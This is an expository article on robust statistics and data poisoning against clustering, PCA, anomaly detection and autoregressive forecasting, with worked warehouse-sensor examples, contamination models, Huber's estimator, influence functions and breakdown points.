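# Unsupervised learning and classical forecasting on adversarially corrupted data

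## Learners without labels, classical forecasts, and models of data corruption

Unsupervised learning finds structure in unlabelled data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning as training on such data. In supervised learning, each example is labelled with its correct output. Classical forecasting predicts the next values of a series from earlier ones. Banks use these methods to sort customers into groups, network monitors to learn what ordinary traffic looks like, and utilities to forecast tomorrow's demand. The methods mostly use the data without checking whether they have been corrupted.

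Someone with access to the data a method will learn from can poison it, which means altering or adding data to change what the method learns. Since the 1960s, statisticians have developed estimators that withstand bad data, in a field called robust statistics. Bahng and Zhang (2026) write in *Robust Statistics*, notes on a lecture at MIT, that the original motive was the possibility of a wrong model of the data, rather than sabotage. Whether these estimators also withstand bad values chosen by an attacker depends on what the attacker can see and change.

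Suppose a temperature sensor in a warehouse records ten hourly readings: 19, 18, 16, 15, 17, 21, 22, 25, 24 and 23 degrees. Their mean is 20. Their median, halfway between the two middle values of 19 and 21, is also 20. An intruder changes the last reading from 23 to 73. The mean rises to 25, which equals the highest original reading, and the median stays at 20. If the intruder had changed the reading to 1,000,023 instead, the mean would have passed 100,000 and the median would still be 20.

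### The learners and the forecasters

In k-means clustering, the analyst chooses a number k, and the algorithm looks for the k centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Each centre is the mean of its group, so k-means is sensitive to extreme values, as the mean is. With k = 2, the uncorrupted readings split into a cold group centred on 17 degrees and a warm group centred on 23. When the readings include the false value of 73, the best solution puts that value in its own cluster and the other nine hours in a single cluster centred near 19.7.

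Hierarchical clustering doesn't require the analyst to choose the number of clusters, k, in advance. It starts with each point as its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. The analyst then cuts the tree of merges at whatever height gives a useful grouping. The distance between two clusters can be that between their nearest members, that between their farthest members, or an average, and the choice affects how much a single stray point can change the clustering.

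Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises data with several columns, such as readings from five sensors, using a few directions that keep as much of the variance as possible. *Distributed Principal Component Analysis for Wireless Sensor Networks* defines it equivalently as centring the measurements and then choosing the directions that minimise the mean squared distance between each measurement and its projection onto them. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of the sample covariance matrix, which holds the average products of the centred columns. Because the matrix is computed from squares and products, a single extreme value can change it greatly. The falsified reading raises the variance of its sensor from 11 to 266. If that sensor were one of five unrelated sensors with otherwise similar variance, the first principal direction would point almost entirely toward it.

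An anomaly detector learns from data that its operators presume to be normal, and flags points that lie far from that data. A common design uses the mean of the training data as a centre and flags points outside a set radius around it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) examines a version that keeps updating its centre as new data arrive.

Among forecasters, the basic model is the autoregression of order p, or AR(p). In the notation of statsmodels' *Autoregressions*, part of the manual for a Python library, with e for the random shock, it reads

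yₜ = δ + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + eₜ.

In an AR(p) model, each value is a constant, plus a weighted sum of the p values before it, plus the shock. A standard fit of AR(1) to the ten honest readings gives φ₁ of about 0.78 and a forecast of 22.3 degrees for the eleventh hour. An ARMA model adds a weighted sum of past shocks. Nobody observes the shocks, so the fitting procedure reconstructs them from the residuals, the differences between the observed values and the fitted model's predictions. ARIMA extends ARMA by first differencing the series to remove a drifting level.

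Exponential smoothing forecasts the next value as a weighted average of all past values, with weights that shrink geometrically as the values get older. With a smoothing parameter of 0.2, the latest value gets a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. Falsifying the latest reading by 50 degrees therefore shifts the next forecast by 10 degrees. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) traces this simplest form to Brown in 1956; later versions add a trend and a seasonal component. *Operational Research* (2023), a broad survey, ranks exponential smoothing and ARIMA among the most popular families for forecasting a single series.

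### What the missing labels take away

An analyst who has labels can investigate a suspicious example by checking whether its label fits, or whether the model predicts a set of trusted examples better without it. Clustering, PCA and anomaly detection have no labels to check against, so an analyst using them may be unable to tell whether a temperature reading of 73 degrees was forged or caused by a fire.

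Worse, the threshold for flagging suspicious readings is computed from the same data. Suppose the warehouse flags any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the operators compute the mean and standard deviation from only the genuine readings, the rule accepts roughly 10 to 30 degrees and flags the 73. If they use all ten readings, including the falsified one, the rule accepts −24 to 74 degrees, and the 73 passes. A more extreme forgery would also pass, because an extreme value pulls the mean toward itself and inflates the standard deviation. Among ten numbers, none can be more than three standard deviations from the mean.

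Forecast errors are somewhat easier to detect, because the next value eventually arrives and can be compared with the forecast. But the same sensor usually reports that value, so an intruder who controls the sensor can falsify the comparison too. There has also been little research on attacks against learning without labels. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023), a systematic review, found only ten papers on attacks against clustering, six of which covered poisoning.

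### Four models of corruption

Proving a method safe requires first specifying what the adversary may do. Huber contamination, the oblivious adversary and strong contamination, listed roughly from weakest to strongest, all limit the contamination fraction ε, the share of data points that may be corrupt. Bounded perturbation limits the size of the changes instead and has no fixed place in this ranking. In the table, n is the number of data points.

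| Model | What the adversary knows | What the adversary may change |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | The true distribution and the method, but none of the data | Picks one bad distribution, from which each point comes with probability ε |
| Oblivious adversary | The true distribution and the method, but none of the data | Fixes εn positions and the values to put there, in advance |
| Strong contamination | The distribution, the method and the whole sample | Replaces any εn points with anything |
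| Bounded perturbation | The distribution, the method and the whole sample | Moves every point, within a limit ρ on the average move |

In Huber's model, introduced in 1964, the data come from a mixture (1−ε)P + εQ, where P is the true distribution and Q is arbitrary. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) classes it as a special case of the oblivious adversary, with the caveat that only the expected number of corruptions is fixed. This matters in small samples. With ten readings and ε = 0.1, there is a 35% chance of no corruption and a 26% chance of two or more bad readings.

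The oblivious adversary can coordinate the false values with one another, which Huber's model rules out. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines this adversary as one that chooses positions and values before the sample is drawn. An oblivious intruder at the warehouse must therefore choose which hour's reading to replace with 73 without seeing the readings. If the hour is one of the five coldest, the median rises to 21.5 degrees. If it is the hour with 21 degrees, the median rises to 20.5, and in the remaining four cases it does not change. On average, the median rises by 0.8 degrees.

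Under strong contamination, the intruder sees the readings before choosing which one to replace, and can therefore overwrite a cold hour and get the 1.5-degree shift every time. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) attributes the intruder's extra power to this choice of which honest points to discard. But one reading forged upward cannot raise the median of these ten above 21.5, however high the forged value. The limit is tighter in larger samples. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows that for n readings from a bell curve, altering one point typically moves the median by an amount of order 1/n, far less than the median's error from chance alone, which is of order 1/√n.

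Bahng and Zhang call strong contamination, which lets an attacker see the entire sample, a natural model of data poisoning. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* defends a similar assumption for anomaly detectors, arguing that an attacker can eavesdrop on the protected application and collect roughly the same innocuous data that the detector trains on. The MIT notes also call the strong model "Huber contamination", but most of the literature does not treat the two as synonyms. Definitions of "oblivious" also differ between papers.

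No method can estimate the mean of an arbitrary distribution once the corrupted fraction ε reaches one half. To argue this, Bahng and Zhang consider two distributions with means far apart. An adversary can replace half the points from either one with draws from the other, so the analyst sees the same even mixture in both cases and cannot tell which half is genuine.

In another model of corruption, bounded perturbation, every point may be slightly off. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024) gives miscalibrated sensors as the everyday example. The mean does well here. It moves by at most ρ, the average shift, and no estimator can avoid an error of that order, because the adversary may push all the points the same way. The median can do worse, so an estimator that is safe under one model of corruption can be the poorer choice under another. If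 the intruder may shift the ten readings by an average of one degree, or ten degrees in total, the mean cannot rise above 21, however the intruder divides the ten degrees. But raising the readings of 19, 21, 22 and 23 to 23.75 takes exactly ten degrees and moves the median from 20 to 23.75.

*Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) explains that each kind of limit corresponds to a distance between distributions. Replacing a share of the points corresponds to the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Moving every point a little corresponds to the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) studies an adversary who does both at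 once.

### Whether seeing the data helps the adversary

Canonne and colleagues report that estimating the mean of a Gaussian takes the same order of samples whether or not the adversary sees the data. They found that it does matter when testing whether the mean is zero or at least a given distance from zero. In very high dimension, the required sample grows with ε³ against an oblivious adversary and with ε² against one who has seen the data, where ε is the fraction of data corrupted. At ε = 1%, the second adversary therefore makes the test require about a hundred times as many samples, leaving logarithmic factors aside. Canonne and colleagues suggest keeping training data secret as a possible partial defence, though their other results indicate that the difference disappears for algorithms that run in a practical amount of time.

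Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, showed that any method that copes with an oblivious adversary can be made to cope with the corresponding adversary who sees all the data. The modified method collects a much larger sample and runs the original on n points drawn from it at random, which works because the draw comes after the adversary has chosen which points to corrupt. The larger sample need only be polynomial in n, though in their theorem it grows as n⁴, and it also depends on the logarithm of the number of values to which the adversary can change a point. The second dependence matters, as shown by a contrived class of distributions that Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) constructed in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*. A learner can learn this class when an oblivious adversary adds points, but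 no amount of data is enough when the adversary sees the sample first.

None of this transfers easily to forecasting, because the theorems assume independent draws and a small random sample of hours no longer shows how one hour follows another.

The value of ε can matter more than the choice of corruption model. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies the task of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. Up to constant factors in the sample size, Huber contamination at 2ε is at least as hard to withstand as a total variation shift of ε, and seeing the data helps the adversary no more than a slight increase in ε. Yet for some pairs of distributions, a test calibrated to slightly too little corruption fails outright, and its two error rates add up to 1 as the sample grows. An analyst may be able to estimate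 ε from past faults when the corruption is accidental, but an adversary has every reason to exceed that estimate.

### When the corruption enters, and what it is for

A forecasting model learns its coefficients from a long history and reads the latest few values each time it produces a forecast. Corrupting the history is poisoning. Corrupting only the latest values, which leaves the coefficients unchanged, is the forecasting counterpart of what *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) and most security papers call evasion, the manipulation of data at test time. If the AR(1) model that learned from the uncorrupted readings receives 73 as its latest value, it forecasts 61 degrees instead of 22.3. Because its coefficients are unchanged, its forecasts return to normal an hour later, when an uncorrupted reading replaces the 73.

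Many forecasters refit whenever a new observation comes in, so a falsified reading becomes both the newest input and part of the history. Refitting the AR(1) model to the ten readings with the 73 included cuts φ₁ from 0.78 to 0.10 and gives a forecast of about 30. This is less absurd than 61, but the harm lasts longer, because the model captures little of the connection between one hour and the next as long as the 73 remains in the history. How a bad value spreads through longer series depends on the model and on how the value got in. A detector that keeps updating its centre is also vulnerable to lasting harm from a bad value.

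Attackers also differ in their goals. Some try to cause general damage, which security researchers call an availability attack, while others try to steer the method toward a chosen result and leave the rest intact, which they call an integrity attack. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2018) applies both terms to unlabeled data. An availability attack changes the clustering as much as possible, while an integrity attack changes the grouping of particular samples without noticeably altering the others. For poisoning in general, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) similarly distinguishes indiscriminate from targeted attacks.

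Steering a forecast to a chosen value usually takes a much smaller forgery than ruining it. The intruder can ruin the warehouse forecast by writing any absurd number, but can make the fixed AR(1) model predict 25 degrees, perhaps so that the cooling comes on an hour early, by writing 26.4 in place of 23. That is only 1.4 degrees above the warmest genuine reading, and it passes the three-standard-deviation rule even when the operators have computed the rule from clean data. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of corrupted points that can move an estimate arbitrarily far from its clean value, so it does not account for an attack this small.

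## Measuring resistance to bad data, 1964–1985

Until the 1960s, most statistical theory assumed that data followed the normal distribution exactly, in which case the mean is the most precise unbiased estimate of the centre. Practitioners knew that their data contained blunders, so they deleted the values that looked wrong and averaged the rest. Formal rules for deletion go back to the 1850s. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, gathered reports from engineering, medicine and seismology and concluded that 5 to 10% of the values in a typical data set are wrong.

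In 1960 the American statistician John Tukey showed how much damage even inconspicuous errors can do. He mixed normal data with a small share of draws from a normal distribution three times as wide. Many of the wide draws land among the good ones, so nobody can pick them out by eye. According to Hampel, when the wide draws make up 10% of the data, the efficiency of the mean falls to about 70%, and the median does better.

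### Why deleting outliers first is not enough

Deletion rules usually count standard deviations from the mean, and the false 73 in the warehouse distorted the mean and standard deviation enough to escape deletion. Several outliers can mask one another in the same way. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) shows that in a small sample, the largest possible distance from the mean, in standard deviations, shrinks as the number of outliers grows. Among twenty readings, a single outlier can lie up to 4.25 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that deletes anything beyond three can catch it. Two equal outliers can lie at most 2.92 away, so the rule flags neither, however extreme they are. Deleting one value at a time doesn't help, because neither value exceeds the limit to begin with.

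Hampel's survey re-examines ten 1905 measurements of how much longer patients slept with one drug than with another. Textbooks had reprinted them for decades as an example of normally distributed data. The largest difference is 4.6 hours, nearly twice the next largest (2.4), but it lies only 2.5 standard deviations from the mean of 1.58. Without it, the mean is 1.24, and the robust estimates Hampel tried all fall between 1.24 and 1.40.

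One remedy is to use measures of centre and spread that a few outliers cannot inflate. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the data from their median. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) gives the usual scaling factor of 1.4826, which makes the MAD an estimate of the standard deviation for normal data. For the ten warehouse readings, including the false 73, the median is 20 and the MAD is 3.5, or 5.2 after scaling, while the ordinary standard deviation is 16.3. A limit of three scaled MADs from the median accepts readings from 4.4 to 35.6 degrees and flags the 73. The sleep measurement of 4.6 lies 5.6 scaled MADs from the median of the sleep data.

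Even a good deletion rule is weak against moderate errors, because it gives a value full weight up to the limit and none just beyond it. Hampel reports simulations in which such rules did about as well as the best robust estimators when the errors lay far from the rest of the data, but considerably worse when the errors were moderate. An attacker who knows the limit would choose moderate errors.

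### Huber's minimax estimator

Peter Huber, a Swiss statistician, replaced deletion with an estimator that limits how hard any value can pull. Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964), considered estimates T that minimise a sum Σρ(xᵢ − T) over the data, and called them M-estimators. Squaring the distances, ρ(t) = t², gives the mean, and taking their absolute values, ρ(t) = |t|, gives the median. Setting the derivative to zero turns the problem into an equation,

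Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0, with ψ = ρ′,

in which ψ is the pull that a point exerts at a given distance. In the mean the pull grows without limit, and in the median every point pulls equally hard.

To choose ψ, Huber set up a game. The statistician picks ψ, and an opponent picks the contaminating distribution H in the mixture (1−ε)Φ + εH, where Φ is the standard normal distribution. The statistician wants the estimate to have a small variance in large samples, and the opponent wants a large one. Multiplied by the sample size, that variance is

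V = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])².

For the mean, V equals (1−ε) + εE_H[x²], so the opponent can make V arbitrarily large by choosing a wide enough H. If ψ stays between −k and k, the opponent does best by putting all the contamination beyond k, and V stays finite.

Huber's solution has ψ(t) = t for distances up to k and holds it at k or −k beyond that. With φ for the normal density, k solves

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1−ε).

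At ε = 10% this gives k = 1.14 standard deviations. The opponent can then raise V to at most 1.49 for Huber's estimator, compared with 1.94 for the median. On clean data, V is 1 for the mean, 1.08 for Huber's estimator and 1.57 for the median. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The opponent does the most harm with fairly inconspicuous contamination, which makes the mixture normal in the middle with exponential tails. This surprised Huber, who had expected much heavier tails.

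For the warehouse readings, with the scaled MAD of 5.2 degrees as the unit, k is 5.9 degrees. Huber's estimate for the readings that include the 73 is 20.3 degrees, compared with a mean of 25. The estimate treats the 73 as if it were 26.2, so the intruder would barely change the estimate by writing a larger number.

The game requires H to be symmetric, so that the false values pull equally in both directions, but no attacker would follow this rule. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, called it "an unpleasant restriction on Nature" and explained the reason for it. One-sided contamination shifts the estimate by an amount that doesn't shrink as data accumulate, while random error does shrink. In a large enough sample only the shift matters, and the median has the smallest worst-case shift. Huber preferred to minimise variance because random error usually matters more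 at the sample sizes and error rates of ordinary practice. For a deliberate attack on a large data set, the shift is the better criterion.

### The influence function

Huber's argument depends on the simple form of the location problem. Frank Hampel, in a 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, developed a tool that applies to almost any estimator. It measures what happens when a tiny share t of the data moves to a single point x. If T(F) is the value of the estimator for the distribution F, and Δₓ is a distribution with all its weight at x, the influence function is

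IF(x; T, F) = lim_{t→0} [T((1−t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t.

For the mean, the influence function is x − μ, where μ is the true mean, so a point twice as far from μ has twice the effect. For the median, it is +1/(2f(m)) when x is above the median m and −1/(2f(m)) when x is below, where f(m) is the density of the data at the median. For an M-estimator T defined by a function ψ, it is ψ(x − T)/E[ψ′], which has the same shape as ψ, so an analyst can read the effect of an outlier directly from ψ.

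An estimator's gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of its influence function. For standard normal data, it is infinite for the mean, 1.25 for the median and 1.53 for Huber's estimator with k = 1.14. Hampel then looked for the most precise estimator of a normal distribution's centre among those with sensitivity below a chosen bound. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) shows that the answer is again Huber's estimator, with k depending on the bound.

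Hampel also proposed M-estimators whose ψ returns gradually to zero, so very distant points have no influence. One of them gave 1.29 for the sleep data. In the simulations Hampel describes, these estimators performed better than Huber's when the data contained distant outliers.

The slope of the influence function also matters, because it describes how an estimate changes when existing values shift slightly, as in rounding. The median's influence function jumps at the centre, so moving the points there slightly can have a comparatively large effect. The adversarial influence function, a later measure, describes the effect of an attacker moving every point slightly.

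### The breakdown point

A gross-error sensitivity describes a vanishing share of bad data and leaves open how much an estimator can take before it becomes useless. Hampel's thesis defined the breakdown point for that purpose, in terms of distributions. In 1983 David Donoho and Huber gave a simpler version for a finite sample, which Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, state in a general form. For an estimate T and a sample X of n points, it is

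ε*(T, X) = min { m/n : sup |T(X′) − T(X)| = ∞ },

where X′ runs over all samples obtained by replacing m points of X with arbitrary values.

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that must be corrupted to move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean it is 1/n, because corrupting one value can move the mean by any amount. For the median, half the points must be corrupted, rounded up if n is odd. Some texts, including the 2025 lecture notes, instead define the breakdown point as the largest fraction that can be corrupted without this happening, which makes the mean's breakdown point zero.

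An estimator that always returned 20 degrees would never break down. Breakdown points are therefore worth comparing only among estimators that shift with the data, so that if every reading rises by five degrees, the estimate does too. Davies and Gather show that no such estimator of a centre has a higher breakdown point than the median. Many estimators match it. In *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, Huber (1984) proved that M-estimators have a breakdown point of one half whenever ψ is bounded and never decreases, as is the case for Huber's own M-estimator.

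### How far a tenth of the data can move the median

The median has a breakdown point of one half, so 10% corruption cannot make its error arbitrarily large, but the size of that error depends on the adversary.

Take a large sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under Huber contamination, the adversary does most harm by putting all the false values on one side, say far to the right. Genuine values then make up a share 1−ε of the data, and the median lands at the point b with half of all the data below it:

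(1−ε)Φ(b) = 1/2.

For ε = 0.1, Φ(b) = 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, so the median of the corrupted data is the 0.556 quantile of the genuine distribution, which lies b = 0.14 standard deviations above the true centre.

With 10% contamination, no estimator that follows the data can guarantee an error below 0.14 standard deviations. If two normal curves are 0.28 standard deviations apart, contaminating 10% of each can produce exactly the same mixture. An analyst who sees that mixture must give one answer for both curves, and it will be wrong by at least 0.14 standard deviations for one of them.

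Under strong contamination the adversary can also choose which genuine points to lose. By overwriting a tenth of the data, all from the low end, with high values, the adversary leaves genuine points only from the 0.1 quantile upward. Half of the corrupted sample must lie below the new median, which is therefore the genuine quantile q with

q − 0.1 = 0.5.

Replacing a tenth of the points can move the median to the 0.6 quantile, 0.25 standard deviations above the centre, but no further, because it shifts the ranks by at most a tenth of the sample. An oblivious adversary moves the median only about 0.14 standard deviations, because it overwrites low and high points alike.

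The same calculations give the shift, in standard deviations, for other values of ε. The second column is ε times the median's gross-error sensitivity of 1.25.

| Share corrupted (ε) | Influence-function estimate | Huber contamination | Strong contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.28 |

A textbook by Hampel and colleagues gives a rule of thumb, reproduced in the 2025 lecture notes, that such linear estimates are quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half of it. For the median, those limits are 12.5% and 25%. The rule fits the column for Huber contamination. Under strong contamination, the estimate is too low by half even when the contaminated fraction is small, because each replacement removes a low point and adds a high one.

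More data will not reduce the shift of 0.25. With 10,000 readings, chance alone moves the median by about 0.013 standard deviations, a twentieth as much. The adversary can also avoid visible outliers by overwriting points from the lower half with ordinary values from the upper half, which a rule based on the median and the MAD would not flag.

Huber's estimator with k = 1.14 and the median both have a breakdown point of one half, but the same attacks move Huber's estimator further than the median when the true standard deviation is known. Huber's estimator shifts by 0.17 under Huber contamination and by 0.31 under strong contamination.

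### High breakdown for spread, regression and covariance

The MAD also has a breakdown point of about one half, provided no values repeat. An estimate of spread can fail by growing without limit or by falling to zero. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven values in which 1.3 occurs five times. Changing one other value from 1.0 to 1.3 makes more than half the sample identical, and the MAD drops from 0.2 to zero, so the breakdown point at that sample is 1/11. A detector that measured distances in MADs would then flag every value other than 1.3. Repeated values are common when instruments round their readings.

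Regression was a harder problem because a point's influence depends on its position among the predictors as well as its residual. The 2025 lecture notes write the influence function as the product of one factor for the residual and another for the position. An M-estimator with a bounded ψ limits only the first factor, so a point with extreme predictor values can tilt the fitted line toward itself until its residual is small. Huber's 2009 paper notes that a single such point can break even least-absolute-deviations regression, the counterpart of the median.

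In 1984 the Belgian statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed least trimmed squares, which fits the model to the points it can fit best. The analyst sets a number h, at least about half of n, and the method finds the coefficients that minimise

r²₍₁₎ + r²₍₂₎ + … + r²₍ₕ₎,

the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. The other n − h points have no effect on the fit. The breakdown point is roughly the share left out, so it approaches one half when h is just over half of n and is about a quarter when h is three quarters of n.

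Rousseeuw applied the same idea to data with several columns in the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes as the counterpart of least trimmed squares. Among all subsets of h points, the MCD picks the tightest cloud, meaning the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The mean of that subset estimates the centre, and its rescaled covariance matrix estimates the spread. The breakdown point is again roughly the share of points left out, up to about one half. An analyst can run PCA on the rescaled matrix instead of the ordinary covariance matrix.

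Rejecting apparent outliers and averaging the rest does much worse in several dimensions. In *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, Donoho and Gasko (1992) found that various methods of this kind have a breakdown point of at most 1/(d+1) in d dimensions, or one sixth for five sensors. Taking the median of each column separately keeps the breakdown point at one half, but the worst-case error can grow with the square root of d. This growth became a central problem after 2010.

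Computing the exact minimum covariance determinant (MCD) is slow, since 100 points contain about 2.4 × 10²³ subsets of 75. Programs therefore search for a good subset without checking them all.

High breakdown can also make an estimate unstable. For a single column of data, the MCD's centre and a least-trimmed-squares fit of a constant are both the average of the h values with the smallest variance. With h = 6, this estimator withstands any four false readings among the ten warehouse readings, as the median does. But in the uncorrupted data, the six coldest and six warmest readings have the same variance, so the method has two equally good answers, 17.7 and 22.3 degrees. Lowering the warmest reading from 25 to 24.9 selects 22.3, and raising it to 25.1 selects 17.7. An intruder who can shift that one reading by 0.2 degrees can therefore move the estimate by more than 4.5 degrees, while the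 mean moves by only 0.02.

The warehouse readings are an extreme case because they form a cold group and a warm group. But Huber's 2009 paper cites a finding by Laurie Davies that all known high-breakdown regression estimators are inherently unstable. It also explains that when observations cluster at a few far-apart settings of the predictors, a high-breakdown fit can give more weight to a value extrapolated from distant clusters than to the observations at the setting itself. Small errors in most of the data, such as rounding, can then distort the fit. Huber had earlier judged, in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (2002), that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% is as foolish as accepting one below 5%.

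### What the measures assume

Huber's variance formula and the usual link between influence functions and variance both hold for independent draws. The breakdown point can be defined without probabilities, but for regression it is measured in corrupted rows, on the assumption that an adversary can alter one row without changing the others. In an autoregression, however, a single false reading appears in several rows, first as the value to predict and then as a predictor.

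All these guarantees also require the corrupted points to be a minority of the data that determine the estimate. In clustering, corrupted points that make up a tenth of the whole data set may be the majority of a small cluster.

The influence function assumes a vanishing share of outliers. Huber warned in a 2009 paper that a bounded influence function therefore doesn't guarantee stability at any actual level of contamination, and he recommended checking the breakdown point as a minimum. He also argued that robust methods should cover deviations too small to detect, which are of order 1/√n in a sample of n points (1% for 10,000 readings), and that analysts should find larger ones by inspecting the data. This approach suits accidental errors better than an attacker who corrupts 10% of the data and makes the false values look ordinary.

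The breakdown point concerns whether errors of any size can move an estimate arbitrarily far. An estimated temperature can in theory move that far, but the coefficient of a stationary AR(1) model must lie between −1 and 1. Davies and Gather point out that one can define distance so that values near those limits count as infinitely far away. Such a definition can mislead, because a series of 100 values with a coefficient of 0.95 is hard to tell from one with a coefficient of 0.9999.

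## Outliers in autoregressive and ARMA models, 1972–2026

A. J. Fox's *Outliers in Time Series* (1972) distinguished two ways an outlier can enter a time series, which complicated the idea that a method that protects a regression from bad rows also protects a forecast. Robust statistics had developed for independent observations, and forecasters had long had little reason to think that time series needed anything different, since an autoregression is itself a regression.

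An additive outlier is a single false reading that does not affect the underlying process. An innovation outlier is a real shock, such as a warehouse loading door left open, and the process carries its effect into later values.

In this example, an AR(1) series with coefficient 0.8 has no ordinary shocks and stays at its mean of 0 until one outlier of size 10 occurs at the second hour.

| Outlier | Observed values | Residuals at the true coefficient |
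|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, −8, 0, 0 |
| Innovation | 0, 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 | 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 |

The innovation outlier looks worse in a plot than the additive outlier but does less harm to the slope estimate. After the shock, the successive pairs (10, 8) and (8, 6.4) lie exactly on the true line, and they are far enough from the other points to help estimate its slope precisely. Muler, Peña and Yohai (2009), in *Robust Estimation for ARMA Models*, point out that ordinary M-estimators can cope with innovation outliers. The additive outlier produces the pair (10, 0), which pulls the estimated slope toward zero.

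Someone who falsifies records produces additive outliers, because causing a real shock would require access to the process itself, for example to put a heater in the warehouse. But a forger who controls several consecutive readings can enter decaying values such as 10, 8, 6.4 and 5.1, which produce residuals that look like those of a real shock.

### One false value, several bad rows

An AR(5) regression on hourly data has one row for each hour. A false value at hour s is the target in row s and a predictor in rows s+1 to s+5, so it corrupts six rows. In an AR(p) regression, a false value corrupts p+1 rows.

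High-breakdown regression methods such as least trimmed squares tolerate bad rows up to about half of the total. If the false values lie far enough apart to share no rows, that guarantee runs out when their share of the series reaches

ε = 50% / (p+1).

The guarantee holds for up to 25% false values in an AR(1) model, 8.3% in an AR(5) model, and 2% in an hourly model that uses all 24 lags of a day. Only the lags that the model uses count, so an hourly model with just lags 1 and 24 loses three rows per false value, and its limit is 16.7%.

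Adjacent false values spoil some of the same rows. In an AR(5) model, a run of ten spoils 15 rows, while ten widely spaced ones spoil 60. Accidental faults often come in runs, because a broken sensor tends to stay broken for a while, and the p+1 rule is then too pessimistic. An adversary, however, can space the false values evenly so that each one spoils p+1 rows. Even past the limit, the estimate doesn't necessarily fail, because all the rows that one false value spoils contain the same false number, which leaves the adversary less freedom than rewriting whole rows would.

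### How placement steers an AR(1) estimate

The position of the false values also decides which way the estimate moves. Suppose a long series has mean 0, variance 1 and a true AR(1) coefficient of 0.8. An intruder adds 10 or −10, which is ten standard deviations, to 5% of the values. The least-squares estimate of the coefficient is the covariance between neighbouring values (the lag-1 covariance) divided by the variance (the lag-0 covariance). Write vₜ for the amount added at hour t, which is zero at 95% of hours. If the intruder chooses the v's without looking at the series, and the signs balance, the products of genuine and false amounts average out, and

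estimate = (0.8 + cov(vₜ, vₜ₋₁)) / (1 + var(vₜ)).

The variance of v is 0.05 × 10² = 5, so the denominator is 6 wherever the false values occur, but the numerator depends on whether they are adjacent.

If the intruder scatters the false values with random signs, each is equally likely to follow one of the same sign or the opposite sign. The covariance of the v's is therefore zero, and the estimate is 0.8/6, or about 0.13.

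If the intruder places the false values in adjacent pairs with equal signs, one hour in forty has a false value that follows another. In those hours, the product of consecutive v's is 100, so the covariance of the v's is 0.025 × 100 = 2.5 and the estimate is 3.3/6 = 0.55. If the signs within each pair are opposite, the covariance is −2.5 and the estimate is −1.7/6, or −0.28.

These errors distort forecasts. When the series is two standard deviations above its mean, the true model predicts a value 1.6 standard deviations above the mean for the next hour. The model with a coefficient of 0.13 predicts 0.27, and the one with −0.28 predicts a value below the mean.

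For a share ε of false values of size k, in standard deviations, the formula becomes

estimate = (φ + εk²c) / (1 + εk²),

where φ is the true coefficient and c is the lag-1 autocorrelation of the falsifications. The estimate is a weighted average of the two. Scattered accidents have c near zero and drag the coefficient toward zero. An adversary can choose c. Runs of five equal falsifications have c = 0.8 and leave the estimate at exactly 0.8, although 5% of the data are false. Longer runs push it above the truth, up to 0.97, and long runs of alternating sign push it down to −0.70.

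Falsifications of ten standard deviations would be easy to catch. At three standard deviations, about half of the false values stay within three standard deviations of the series mean, and scattered ones still lower the estimated autoregressive coefficient from 0.8 to 0.55. An intruder who can read the series before altering it could do more harm by matching the signs of the falsifications to the genuine values, and later researchers developed attacks that optimise such choices.

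### Influence and breakdown for dependent data

Hampel's influence function measures the effect of placing a little data at one point x, so it has no place for timing. Martin and Yohai (1986), in *Influence Functionals for Time Series*, built a version that does. They describe the observed series as

yₜ = (1 − zₜ)xₜ + zₜwₜ,

where x is the genuine process, w is a contaminating process, and z is a sequence of zeros and ones that switches between them. The influence functional is the rate at which the estimate moves as the share of ones rises from zero. Its argument is the whole pattern of contamination, including whether the ones arrive singly or in patches.

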